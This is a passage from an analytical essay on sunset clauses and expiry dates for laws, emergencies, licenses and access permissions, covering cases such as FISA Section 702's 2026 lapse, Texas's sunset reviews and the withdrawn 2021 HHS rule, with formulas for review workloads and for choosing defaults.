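The gains tapered off about five years after adoption, which agrees with the older record. Jones and Quandt think the first reviews eliminated low-value agencies and left later reviews with less to do. The slowdown in closures during the 1980s also suggests this, whether or not the effect on growth was large.

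### What an end date does to the first vote

Renewal rates matter to anyone deciding whether to accept a temporary law as a compromise. Some Knesset members said they would oppose a bill if it were permanent but support it as a temporary one. Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel studied a random sample of 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007 to 2009 and found that 13% of temporary bills passed, compared with 5% of permanent ones. The end date may not be the reason, because temporary bills may differ from permanent ones in other ways.

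Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested the effect directly by randomly assigning 1,639 American adults to read and rate one of 18 versions of a proposed law. The law dealt with either drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant. It had no end date, an ordinary sunset clause, or a conditional one that depended on an evaluation of whether the law worked.

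The sunset clauses did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, meaning a concession that the other side does not return. Liberals who read a conservative law with a sunset clause also thought better of its sponsors' intentions and had more faith that a future Congress would change the law if it failed.

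The researchers offer several explanations for the difference, including that liberals may care more about evidence or may have cared more about these two health topics, but tested none of them. The participants were ordinary adults reading short descriptions in the fall of 2019, and legislators, who negotiate for a living, may react differently. The difference between the parties is therefore less certain than the general finding that an end date can win support from opponents.

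Whether those opponents have made a good deal depends on the chance of renewal. Suppose that a law does an opponent harm h each year. At a yearly discount factor of 0.9, Gersen's arithmetic for benefits gives a total harm of 10h from a permanent law and 2.71h from one that certainly ends after three years. If there is a chance r that the legislature makes the law permanent when it expires, the expected cost is

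2.71h + r × 7.29h.

With r at 0.8, this comes to about 8.5h. The compromise has removed about 15% of the harm, but an opponent who took the end date at face value would think it had removed nearly three quarters. Underhill and Ayres conclude that if end dates win over only liberals, and both parties are equally good at getting their laws renewed, policy will become more conservative over time.

Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit argue that legislatures should not make a law temporary merely to overcome opposition, whichever party benefits. A legislator who accepts such a deal anyway could at least ask for terms that make the second vote a genuine reassessment of the law.

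### The rates side by side

None of these researchers measured how often a reassessment came before renewal. The American figures count reviews, so they may leave out agencies that a legislature renewed without a review. They also don't distinguish a thousand-hour evaluation from a quick vote.

The figure 21% appears three times in the table below by coincidence. The first covers a broad set of agencies, the second covers one state's regulatory statutes, and the third covers a sample in which more than half of the reviews come from Ohio. The Israeli laws cannot be compared with any of the American cases because many temporary laws were never meant to continue. The eight abolished licenses are not in the table because nobody has counted how many licenses came up for review over the same 40 years.

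| Record | Cases | Ended | Continued | Evidence of reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies in US states, 1977–1981 (Stephens) | About 1,130 | 18% (21% without Arkansas in 1979 and 1981) | 38% with changes, 44% with little or none (44% and 35% without Arkansas) | About three quarters of states required an evaluation of every agency |
| Florida regulatory statutes, 1978–1980 (Stephens) | 62 | 21% | 60% with substantial changes, 19% with minor ones | Legislators changed every statute they renewed |
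| Boards and laws in 11 US states, 2005–2014 (Baugus and Bose) | 505 | 21% (11% without Ohio) | 79% (89% without Ohio), with or without changes | All had a review, of varying depth |
| Temporary laws in Israel (Bar-Siman-Tov) | No figure | Most | No figure | No rate, but the study challenges the link with better regulation |

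## Deciding what happens if nobody acts by the deadline

Anyone who sets an expiry date also has to decide what happens if nobody acts by then. This default often determines the outcome, because legislatures run out of time, agencies fall behind and managers ignore emails. The table lists five defaults now in use.

| Default | Where it applies | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Authority renews itself | Rule-making powers under the EU AI Act | An opponent must object in time to end it |
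| One official renews it by notice | US national emergencies | The president must publish a notice to keep it |
| Authority continues while a renewal application is pending | US federal licenses | The holder must apply in time to keep it |
| An administrator chooses the default in advance | Access reviews in company software | Depends on the setting |
| Authority stops | Idaho's administrative rules | The legislature must pass a bill to keep it |

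### Renewal unless somebody objects

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission update some of the Act's details, including the list of high-risk uses, through "delegated acts", which don't require a new law. According to the consolidated text on the Commission's *Article 97* page, most of these powers last five years from August 1, 2024, and two newer ones five years from July 27, 2026. The Commission must report on the powers at least nine months before each term ends. They then renew automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end of the term.

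For the older powers, the report is due around the start of November 2028, and the last chance to object comes about six months later. The article doesn't require either institution to discuss the report or hold a vote. No term has ended yet, so there is no record to judge. The European Court of Auditors found that lawmakers seldom responded to the Commission's reviews, which is not encouraging, and here the Commission will be reporting on its own powers.

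The deadline may matter little, because the Parliament or the Council can also revoke the powers at any time. An institution that failed to object in May 2029 could still revoke them in June. The five-year term therefore adds little except the report, which makes it closer to a review clause than to an expiry rule. But revocation is not easy for the Parliament, because the EU treaties require a majority of all its members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote to keep the powers.

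Tacit renewal still has a fair case here. If the powers lapsed, the list of high-risk uses would stay in force, but the Commission could no longer correct it. A new kind of harmful system might then stay off the list until the EU passed another law. Before choosing a default, a drafter should ask who would lose protection if the authority lapsed, because the public may be less safe without a power to update safety rules.

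### Renewal by one person's notice

In the US, a president who declares a national emergency gains special powers, many of them used for economic sanctions. Congress tried to limit these powers in the National Emergencies Act of 1976. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO, lists three safeguards. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it, Congress could end it at any time without the president's signature, and every six months Congress would consider whether to end it.

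The second safeguard ended in 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not use such resolutions to bypass the president, as Diamond (2026) explains in *One Emergency After Another*. Congress now needs a two-thirds majority to end an emergency over a veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, but The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* notes that they lacked the votes to override his veto.

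That leaves the annual expiry date, which a president can postpone by publishing a notice. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists all 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026. Trump had renewed 44 of them in the preceding twelve months. Of those, 24 were more than ten years old, including 12 that were more than twenty. The oldest, which concerns Iranian government property, dates from November 1979. The Preamble puts the number of active emergencies at 48, which can include declarations too recent to have needed renewal.

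An emergency's age alone does not show that renewing it was wrong, since a hostile government can remain hostile for decades. But the Act requires only a notice that the emergency will continue, not evidence that it should. On March 24, 2026, Trump signed four such notices, covering South Sudan, malicious cyber activity, Russia and the trade deficit. Diamond reports that when Trump extended his 2025 energy emergency for a second year, he offered no further explanation.

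Most emergencies that ended did so because a president revoked them by order. Congress ended one, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. Expiry dates have had little effect. The Brennan Center records that an emergency over Russian uranium expired in 2013, but a newer declaration already protected the same property. Four others, including one for the 2009 flu pandemic, have no recorded renewal or termination. An emergency over Iran's oil industry technically lapsed for two months because the previous president had renewed it early, in January 2017, and the next notice did not come until March 2018.

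Unlike tacit renewal, this default requires someone to act to keep the authority, but that person is also its user. An expiry date puts little pressure on a holder who can renew alone, with almost no effort and without giving reasons.

### Continuation while an application is pending

Many licensing laws have to address cases where the holder applied for renewal on time but the agency has not yet answered. Under the general US federal rule, in the Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. § 558(c)), if the holder of a license for a continuing activity files a timely and sufficient renewal application, the license stays valid until the agency makes a final decision.

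The rule is fair to the holder, who should not have to close a business because an official is behind with the paperwork. But it creates an automatic bridging extension with no fixed length, which can last for years. The owner of the Indian Point nuclear power station in New York applied in 2007 to renew the licenses for two reactors. The license for one of them, Unit 2, was due to expire in September 2013, but the reactor kept running under it until regulators issued a new one in September 2018.

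During those five years the regulator still inspected the plant and could have ordered it to shut down, but it had no deadline for deciding on the renewal. A holder who expects a refusal gains from every month of delay, and an agency with a backlog faces no immediate consequence for letting an easy-looking file wait. The EU has a similar arrangement for late pesticide reviews, although there the Commission has to grant each extension.

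A drafter can limit the delay and still keep the rule fair. The rule can protect only holders who apply early enough for a normal review to finish. The US nuclear regulator, for example, generally requires reactor owners to apply at least five years before expiry if they want this protection. The rule can also cap the continuation or let the agency add temporary conditions while it decides. Applicants should also have to update their applications, because an AI company could replace its model several times during a five-year wait, leaving the agency to review one that is no longer in use.

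### When the reviewer does not answer

Companies face a smaller version of the same problem whenever they ask managers to confirm who still needs access to which systems. Microsoft's Entra ID, which many companies use to control access, lets an administrator choose in advance what happens if a reviewer does not respond. The four settings are:

- **No change:** the person keeps the access.
- **Remove access:** the access ends.
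- **Approve access:** the software approves continued access.
- **Take recommendations:** the software follows its own recommendation, which can depend on whether the person has signed in during the past 30 days.

If nobody acts, "no change" and "approve access" both renew the authorization, while "remove access" ends it. "Take recommendations" uses some current evidence, but recent activity shows only that an account is in use, not that it should be. For example, an AI agent that runs every night would look active long after its owner had stopped reading the results.

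A separate setting determines whether the software applies review results automatically. If an administrator turns it off, someone has to apply them by hand, so access can continue after a reviewer has refused it. Anyone checking such a system should confirm that refused accounts lost their access.

To choose between stopping and continuing, it helps to compare how long each kind of mistake lasts. Let s be the share of unanswered permissions that people still need. Wrongly stopping one costs a per day for the A days it takes to restore it. Wrongly continuing one costs b per day for the B days until the next review. Stopping is the better default if

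(1 − s) × b × B > s × a × A.

Suppose people still need 95% of the unanswered permissions, an administrator can restore access in two days, and reviews happen once a year. The left side is 18.25b and the right side is 1.9a. Stopping is better unless a day without needed access does more than about ten times as much harm as a day of unneeded access. Stopping is therefore better for many office tools, but probably not for software that a hospital ward relies on.

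The repair time makes a large difference. If restoring the authority took 100 days, as it might for a law, the right side would rise to 95a. Stopping would then be better only if a day of unneeded authority did more than five times as much harm as a day without needed authority. A default that suits an agent's access to a calendar can therefore be a poor one for a statute.

### Idaho's rules expire in 2019

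Idaho uses the strictest of the five defaults. Its agencies' rules expire every year on July 1 unless the legislature extends them, which it normally does with a single bill at the end of its session. In April 2019 the two chambers disagreed over how to review rules and adjourned without passing that bill. The whole administrative code, 736 chapters and more than 8,000 pages, was due to expire that July.

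Governor Brad Little had agencies reissue most of the code as temporary rules, effective as the old ones expired, so the state still had rules in July. The agencies dropped the rest, mainly material they considered outdated or unnecessary. The legislature could then consider the reissued rules at its next session.

The episode supports part of the argument for a hard stop. In an ordinary year, an official had to justify the effort of removing an old rule, but in 2019 somebody had to choose to keep each chapter. Agencies removed material that the legislature's annual bill would presumably have renewed along with everything else.

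The review was limited, however. Between the legislature's departure on April 11 and July 1, the agencies had 81 days, or about 100 pages a day across the state government. That is enough time to spot a rule for a program that no longer exists, but hardly enough to find out whether a safety rule prevents injuries. The expiry date was also supposed to involve the legislature, but because the legislature failed to decide, the decision moved to the governor and the agencies that had written the rules. If the agencies had not been able to reissue rules quickly, the legislature might have had to return for a special session.

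### Money after the expiry date

A rule can lapse while the activity it covered continues under another source of authority. US federal spending is the largest example. Congress usually passes one law to authorize spending on a program and a separate appropriation each year to supply the money. Many of the authorizing laws have end dates. House rules generally bar appropriations for programs without a current authorization, but the House regularly waives those rules.

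According to the Congressional Budget Office, $516 billion of appropriations in fiscal year 2024 went to programs covered by 491 expired authorizations. The largest item, at about $119 billion, was veterans' medical care, whose authorization expired in 1998. These programs still get some scrutiny because Congress votes on how much to spend on them. But the funding lets them continue even if nobody reconsiders their purpose and design, which are set by the authorizing law.

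Hardly anyone in Congress would close the veterans' hospitals because their authorization had expired. The hospitals' supporters know this, so the expiry date gives Congress little of the bargaining power that such dates may give state legislatures over their agencies.

Presidents have also used one temporary power to replace another. When the main US export control law was about to lapse in August 2001, President Bush declared a national emergency to keep the export regulations in force under emergency powers. The Brennan Center lists six emergencies declared for this purpose, the first in 1983. Congress passed a permanent export control law in 2018, but President Trump renewed the 2001 emergency again in August 2025.

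### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a court order for each target. Agencies also pick up messages between those targets and Americans. Critics in both parties want officials to get a warrant before searching that material for an American's communications. Congress passed the law in 2008 with an end date and has reset the date at each renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

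The latest term was due to end on April 20, 2026. Congress then made five attempts to extend it in eight weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Proposed extension | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Night of April 16–17 | Five years, with revisions | Failed in the House |
| Night of April 16–17 | 18 months | Failed in the House |
| April 17 | To April 30 | Passed both chambers by voice vote |
| April 30 | To June 12 | Passed the Senate, then the House by 261 to 111 |
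| June 11 | To July 2 | Failed in the House by 198 to 218 |

*Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies* (Cappelletti and Mascaro, 2026) reports that on the first night, House leaders proposed a five-year renewal under which only FBI attorneys could authorize searches for Americans' data. When that failed, they tried the 18-month renewal that Trump wanted, but about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats to block it. Shortly after 2 a.m., the House agreed to the ten-day extension without a recorded vote. Neither chamber had settled the dispute by the new deadline, so Congress added six more weeks (*Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

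During those six weeks, the two sides moved closer to a three-year renewal with moderate reforms but no warrant requirement, according to the NPR report *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (Michigan Public, 2026). Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had been willing to renew the law refused while he was the choice, because they feared he would misuse the information.

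The House voted on a third short extension on June 11. Peller, Pecorin and Hutzler (2026), in *House and Senate fail to pass short-term extension of FISA*, report that 19 Republicans opposed it and seven Democrats supported it. House leaders had chosen a procedure that required a two-thirds majority, or 278 of the 416 votes cast. Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 581* (2026) shows that the bill did not reach even a simple majority. The Senate also failed to pass an extension, and the law expired at the end of June 12.

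### Why collection continued after June 12

Collection under Section 702 depends on certifications, which set out the procedures agencies must follow. The surveillance court approves these certifications for up to a year at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that although the law was automatically repealed on June 12, a transition clause keeps any existing order or directive in effect until its own expiry date.

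The court reportedly approved the current certifications shortly before the law was due to expire. The order was still unpublished in late June, and the Congressional Research Service relied on statements by lawmakers and congressional aides that the court had approved a year of surveillance in March. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) gives the approval date as March 17. On that basis, collection can continue until March 17, 2027, 278 days after the law expired.

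Companies still have to cooperate. Before the lapse, NHPR's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026) predicted that a lapse would probably lead to lawsuits from companies that provide the data. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, considered such challenges weak. A company that refuses a valid directive risks a fine of at least $250,000 a day, while the law still protects companies that comply from being sued. Yahoo refused in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired, and the court ordered it to comply.

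The transition clause lets agencies wind down unfinished work and presumably also add new targets until March, because the court approves general procedures rather than individual targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a report from the online privacy community anoni.net.

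If the certifications expire without a new law, the government will generally have to seek an individual court order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court approved 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025, so individual orders could replace only a small part of the program. The government may have other ways to collect the information, and in June two senior Republican senators urged the administration to look for them and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap.

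By November the push for renewal had resumed. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees also wanted renewal before the new Congress took office. As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether the defense bill would include it.

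In general, authority under an expired law can last as long as the longest permission issued under it. If the court had approved the Section 702 certifications the day before the law expired, collection could have continued for almost another year. Drafters can prevent this by requiring every permission to end no later than the law does. If a sudden stop would be dangerous, they can allow a fixed period for finishing existing work but forbid new uses.

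### Does a hard stop force a decision?

Supporters of hard stops argue that nobody will make time for a difficult review until authority is about to end. Critics reply that lawmakers facing a deadline will postpone it. Section 702 offers some evidence for both views.

The previous renewal largely supports the first. Congress used the defense bill for fiscal year 2024 to move the law's end date to April 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024), published two days before the new deadline, gave it as April 19. Congress then renewed the law for two years with changed terms, including one that made the FBI's internal approval procedures for searches of Americans' data legally binding. Those searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to FBI figures cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the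 warrant dispute*. The FBI already had such procedures before Congress made them binding, so the law does not explain the whole drop. Still, Congress made a real decision after one temporary extension.

In 2026 the critics' prediction came true twice, when Congress moved the deadline by ten days and then by 43. The ten-day extension resolved nothing, but the 43-day one gave negotiators time to approach a deal. A bridging extension is therefore not always a way to avoid deciding, although two in a row suggest that the deadline does little to force a decision.

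The third extension failed, which we would not expect from the critics' argument. The transition clause may explain why, since refusing was much easier when the program would not stop the next morning. Before the vote, the Brennan Center told members of Congress that surveillance would continue until March 2027, so they did not have to accept a renewal without reforms. Even Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid.

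The same clause removed most of the pressure to reach an agreement over the summer. In *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Guariglia (2026) links the rush in November to the approaching date when the program would actually shut down. The foundation and more than 25 other groups objected that adding the renewal to the defense bill would deny it a proper debate and vote. If Congress renews the law that way, the shutdown date will have led it to make a decision, but perhaps without reassessing the law.

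The June refusal was not a full reassessment either. Support collapsed because of an appointment, not because of new evidence about how the program worked. The appointment was still a relevant reason for Democrats to refuse, since the character of the person in charge matters when deciding whether to grant a surveillance power.

These cases suggest that a hard stop works best where people can tolerate a short lapse and fix mistakes quickly. If a lapse would be intolerable, those in charge will find a way around it, as Idaho's governor did with temporary rules and as Congress does with appropriations. An authority that lapses may also be restored later, as the EU's permission for companies to scan private messages was. This judgment rests on a handful of cases, most of them American, and the political conflict in Washington in 2026 was unusually bitter.

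A drafter who expects a bridging extension can set its terms in advance. The rule might allow one extension of 60 days, require a published reason, and subtract the 60 days from the next term so that the holder gains no extra time from the delay. It might also forbid new uses during the extension, which would give the holder a reason to want the review finished. These limits can bind an agency or a company's administrators, but a legislature can change them by passing another law.

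A narrower fallback can also make it more believable that a reviewer would refuse renewal. When Section 215 expired in 2020, the government kept the more limited business-records power from 1998. Similarly, an AI agent could lose permission to edit files but still be able to read them if nobody renewed its authorization. The reviewer could then refuse full access without shutting down the work.

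## Giving the review enough time, staff and evidence

A reviewer can refuse the right cases only with enough time to find them. If an organization has N authorizations, each with a term of T years, and a proper review takes h hours, its reviewers need

Nh/T hours a year.

An organization with 2,000 agent permissions on two-year terms has an average of 1,000 renewals a year. At ten hours each, these take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time reviewers who each spend 1,600 hours a year on cases. With only three reviewers, each renewal gets 4.8 hours. Cutting the term to one year doubles the number of renewals and leaves 2.4 hours for each, even though the shorter term looks stricter.

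The same formula gives the shortest term that a given staff can support. Three reviewers can spend ten hours on every case only if terms last at least 20,000/4,800 years, or about four years and two months. An organization that wants shorter terms has to hire more reviewers, grant fewer permissions or spend less time on most cases.

Reviewers can screen every case briefly and review only some in full. If screening takes s hours and a share q of cases go on to a full review, the yearly load is N(s + qh)/T. With a one-hour screening and a 20-hour full review for the riskiest 15%, the 2,000 permissions need 4,000 hours a year, which three reviewers can manage. This works only if the screening correctly identifies the riskiest cases.

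### How Texas reviews its agencies

Texas has one of the best-equipped review bodies. Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) sets out its procedure, which for agencies due to expire in 2027 runs as follows:

1. By September 1, 2025, the agency sends the commission an evaluation of its own work.
2. The commission's staff check that evaluation, consult the state's budget and audit offices, take confidential comments from the public and publish a report.
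3. The commission holds a public hearing and votes at a later meeting on what to recommend.
4. Between January and June 2027, the legislature considers a bill to continue the agency for up to 12 years.
5. If no bill passes, the agency closes, though it can keep its powers for up to a year while it winds up its business.

The agency's evidence is due about 16 months before the legislature meets. The staff don't have to rely on it, because they can inspect privileged records and attend closed meetings. They must ask whether the public still needs the agency and whether a less restrictive method would protect people just as well. The law now also requires them to assess how the agency uses AI systems and oversees their use.

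Ten of the Texas commission's 12 members are legislators, so its findings reach people who can vote to let an agency close. The other two represent the public, and the law bars lobbyists and anyone regulated by an agency under review from those seats. Since 2001, the legislature has passed 80% of the commission's recommendations for changes in law. France also gave the evaluation of its camera trial to a separate committee, but such a committee needs a way to get its findings to the people who decide.

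The commission reports $1.1 billion in savings and added revenue since 1985, a return of $17 for every dollar it received. That implies funding of about $65 million over 40 years, or $1.6 million a year, enough for perhaps two or three dozen people. About 11 agencies come up for review in an average year. If 20 staff worked on them full time, each agency would get about 2,900 staff hours, nearly six times as many as a typical state review took in Stephens's survey.

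Since 1977 the commission has carried out 603 reviews. Texas abolished 42 of the agencies and programs (7%) and merged or transferred another 54 (9%). The commission gives no total for agencies that continued with changes, but its reviews of 13 bodies in 2024 and 2025 produced 100 changes in law, seven funding recommendations and 106 instructions to managers. Few of those bodies can therefore have continued unchanged.

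### When Texas extended agencies anyway

Even with this preparation, Texas has sometimes extended agencies without fully reviewing them or without acting on a completed review. In 2017 the legislature adjourned without continuing the state medical board and four boards that licensed mental health professionals, although the commission had just reviewed them. The governor called a special session, and legislators gave the boards two more years. That extension led to a decision in 2019, when legislators continued the medical board and combined the other four under a new agency.

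The plumbing board's bill failed in 2019. Governor Greg Abbott kept the board open until the next session with emergency powers he was using after Hurricane Harvey. Presidents had kept the federal export controls in force in much the same way.

Other extensions followed a narrower review. The 2015 review of the Texas Education Agency considered only whether the commission's recommendations from the previous session were still appropriate, and the next full review is due in 2029. The legislature can also move review dates, so the gap between reviews can exceed the 12 years that the law sets as the limit for each continuation. The insurance department was last reviewed in 2011 and is next due in 2029, and the board that licenses architects will go 20 years between reviews, from 2013 to 2033.

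### The health department's rule of 2021

On January 19, 2021, the last full day of Donald Trump's first term, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that would have put end dates on nearly all its regulations. Each would have expired ten years after the department issued or last reviewed it, except that older regulations would have had about five years from the rule's effective date.

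To keep a regulation, the department first had to assess whether it significantly affected a substantial number of small businesses and other small organizations. If it did, the department had to do a longer review. If that review found that the regulation should change, the department generally had two years to amend or repeal it. The head of the department could postpone an expiry once, for up to a year.

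A 1980 law already required agencies to review such regulations periodically. The department argued in 2021 that it would not do enough reviews without the threat of expiry. One supporter added that the backlog would grow as officials wrote more rules.

Under President Biden, the department reversed its position. HHS's *Withdrawing Rule on Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2022) estimates that the rule would have required 3,574 assessments and 530 longer reviews over ten years. The two administrations disagreed greatly about how long these would take. The last row below applies each administration's estimate of the hours to the 2022 caseload, using HHS's assumption that each employee would do 1,160 hours of review work a year.

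| | 2021 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per assessment | 3–10 | 40–100 |
| Hours per longer review | 40–100 for most, 250–500 for the oldest regulations | 500–1,000 |
| Full-time staff in each of the first five years | About 7–18 | 67–146 |

Neither estimate is neutral, since the outside economist who drafted the first also filed comments supporting the rule, and the second comes from officials who were withdrawing it. But three hours is clearly too few for an assessment, because staff had to open a public docket, gather data, consider comments and publish their full analysis each time. AAFP, which represents family doctors, pointed out that the rule came with no designated funding for this work.

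More than 500 people and organizations commented on the proposal, and almost all opposed it. Opponents included state governments, tribes, medical groups and large industry associations. Many feared that reviews would take staff away from work on the COVID-19 pandemic, or that rules on who qualifies for health programs would lapse by accident. HHS later added that a future administration could repeal regulations by not reviewing them. It also concluded that the rule was unlawful, because an agency must consider the facts behind a particular regulation before ending it.

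Santa Clara County, California, and other plaintiffs sued over the 2021 rule in March of that year. HHS postponed the rule twice and withdrew it in May 2022, before it took effect, so nobody knows how many regulations would have expired. In the rule, HHS said it did not intend to let any regulation simply expire. With too few staff, the easiest way to prevent that would have been to make the assessments shallow.

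The rule also called for the wrong evidence, because a regulation with little effect on small businesses would have passed the assessment whether or not it protected patients. Screening saves time only if it tests for the harm that the full review should prevent. For an agent's permission, that might mean checking what data the agent can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions.

### Spreading out the dates

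Much of the HHS workload would have fallen in the first five years, because about two thirds of the department's regulations were already more than ten years old. HHS expected 683 assessments a year in that period and 32 a year in the next five. Spreading the same work evenly over ten years would have roughly halved the number of full-time staff needed at the peak, to between 35 and 77.

HHS considered taking ten years for the first round of reviews and objected that this would mostly shift the burden to later years. The total hours would be about the same, but a department can more easily keep 50 analysts for ten years than hire 100 for five and then dismiss nearly all of them.

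Texas has a milder version of the problem. Its current schedule has 16 reviews for 2027, 34 for 2029 and 10 for 2037, though the legislature can still move agencies or add new ones. If the staff stays the same size, an agency due in 2029 will get less than half as much review time as one due in 2027.

It can be useful, however, for related permissions to expire together. Texas will review most of its health licensing boards in 2033, which lets the staff compare them and spot duplicated work. A company could likewise review all the agents that use its payroll system in one month and all those that use its customer records in another. Giving every permission in the company the same end date, such as December 31, would overload its reviewers for no benefit.

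### Australia's ten-year limit and its exemptions

Australia has a general expiry rule for legislative instruments, the detailed rules that ministers and agencies make under powers from Parliament. Many end automatically after ten years, according to the Australian Government's *Lists of Sunsetting Legislative Instruments*. On the first sitting day within the 18 months before the expiry date, the attorney-general must give both houses of Parliament a list of the instruments due to expire.

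Departments therefore get plenty of warning, but some may still miss the date. The law firm Maddocks told agencies in *Don’t let the sunset on your legislative instruments* (2017) that it was "all too easy" to run out of time and advised them to plan many months ahead.

The law provides several ways to avoid an expiry. The attorney-general can postpone a date, or align several dates so that officials can review related instruments together (Australian Government, 2014). Parliament can also vote to keep an instrument in force. The *Legislation (Exemptions and Other Matters) Regulation 2015* (Australian Government, 2015) lists classes of instruments and particular instruments that never expire.

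Stephen Argument, a legal adviser to the Senate committee that examined delegated legislation from 2013 to 2018, writes that the exemption for the Migration Regulations, which govern visas, "seriously undermined" the whole system and arguably encouraged others to seek exemptions. His concern is reasonable. An exemption reduces the caseload, but the rules that take longest to review are often those that affect people most. Setting a longer term or reviewing the rules in parts would also reduce the workload while keeping an end date.

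An Australian department can remake an expiring instrument after months of study or none at all, so the number of remade instruments would not show how many were reassessed.

US energy regulators started with a small number of rules. According to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Final Rules to Sunset Certain Energy Regulations* (2025), a presidential order of April 2025 required several agencies to let energy regulations expire unless a public review justified them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose 53 that it considered outdated or unnecessary. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Streamlines Rules with Sunset Provisions* explains that these rules expire after one year unless FERC takes public comments on their costs and benefits and extends them.

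FERC can study 53 regulations properly, but it chose ones it already wanted to remove, so their expiry would show little about how it would treat rules it values. FERC did remove the end date from one regulation after receiving a significant objection during public comment (*Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting To Unleash American*, 2025). The other regulations are due to expire in early December 2026.

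### Who has to make the case

The burden of proof at renewal determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. In Texas, the burden falls on the agency, which must show the legislature that it provides a necessary service effectively, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission. Under the EU AI Act's tacit renewal, an opponent must persuade the Parliament or the Council to object. The HHS rule required officials to complete an analysis, but nobody had to show that a regulation was worth keeping.

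Who has the burden of proof matters more when reviewers are short of time. A reviewer with ten hours can often settle whether an agent still needs access to payroll. With 2.4 hours, more cases will remain unclear. If the objector has the burden, the reviewer renews all the unclear cases, including many bad ones. If the holder has the burden, the reviewer should refuse them, which will stop some useful work and bring complaints.

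For most AI permissions, the holder should have to prove that renewal is justified. The company running an agent has its logs and error reports, while the people whose records the agent reads may not know it exists. If missing evidence counts against renewal, the company has a reason to provide the logs and reports. The reviewer can also reject an incomplete file in a few minutes, which leaves more time for complete ones.

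When a rule that protects the public, such as a food safety rule, comes up for renewal, few of the people who benefit will file evidence, because they are numerous and scattered. The companies that pay to comply with the rule are more likely to file it. If the rule's supporters have to prove that it should be renewed, a useful rule may lapse because nobody had the time and money to defend it. A public body should gather the evidence on both sides in such cases, and it needs a budget for doing so.

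### Limits on the number of renewals

Texas limits how long each continuation lasts but not how many an agency can have. The US Energy Department's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) proposed a similar arrangement for the department's own regulations, under which it could extend an end date any number of times, but never to more than five years ahead. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*, the department withdrew that rule after adverse comments, though a parallel proposal remains open.

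Limiting how many times an authorization can be renewed after a full reassessment is hard to justify, because the limit would eventually end authorizations that had passed every time. A limit on extensions granted without a reassessment makes more sense, such as the single postponement HHS allowed. A drafter worried that reviewers will copy the previous file could require a fresh application after, say, every third renewal. The holder would then have to submit all the evidence again, so each of those reviews would take longer and the yearly workload would rise.

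### Does review cost more than it saves?

South Carolina dropped its sunset reviews because of their cost, while Texas's sunset commission reports that its own reviews save 17 times its funding. That comparison leaves out the time agencies spend on their evaluations.

The savings can also depend on a few large items. The commission expects its 2024–25 reviews to save about $135 million over five years. Changes to the prison system account for an estimated $151 million in savings, so the other reviews in that cycle are expected to cost the state about $16 million overall. Better data on parole decisions or stronger computer security may be worth that cost, but a budget total doesn't measure their value.

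Reviews can also take up outsiders' time. HHS estimated that the public would have spent between 331,000 and 994,000 hours a year commenting on its reviews during the first five years, at least four times as long as its own staff. These figures assume 486 comments on every longer review, which seems high for obscure regulations. Even so, an organization that invites comments on every renewal should count the time people will spend writing them.

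The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, also objects that because the legislature has to pass a bill to keep an agency open, special interests can use that bill to expand government. A thorough review does not prevent this, since legislators can add provisions after the staff have finished it. A legislature could reduce the risk by voting on the renewal separately from unrelated changes.

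For a large set of similar permissions, a rough calculation can show whether a review is worthwhile. As before, p is the share of permissions that should end, and the reviewer refuses a share d of those and a share f of the good ones. A bad permission does harm H before its next expiry date, and a wrongful refusal costs L. If an hour of review costs c, a review of h hours is worthwhile on average when

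p × d × H > c × h + (1 − p) × f × L.

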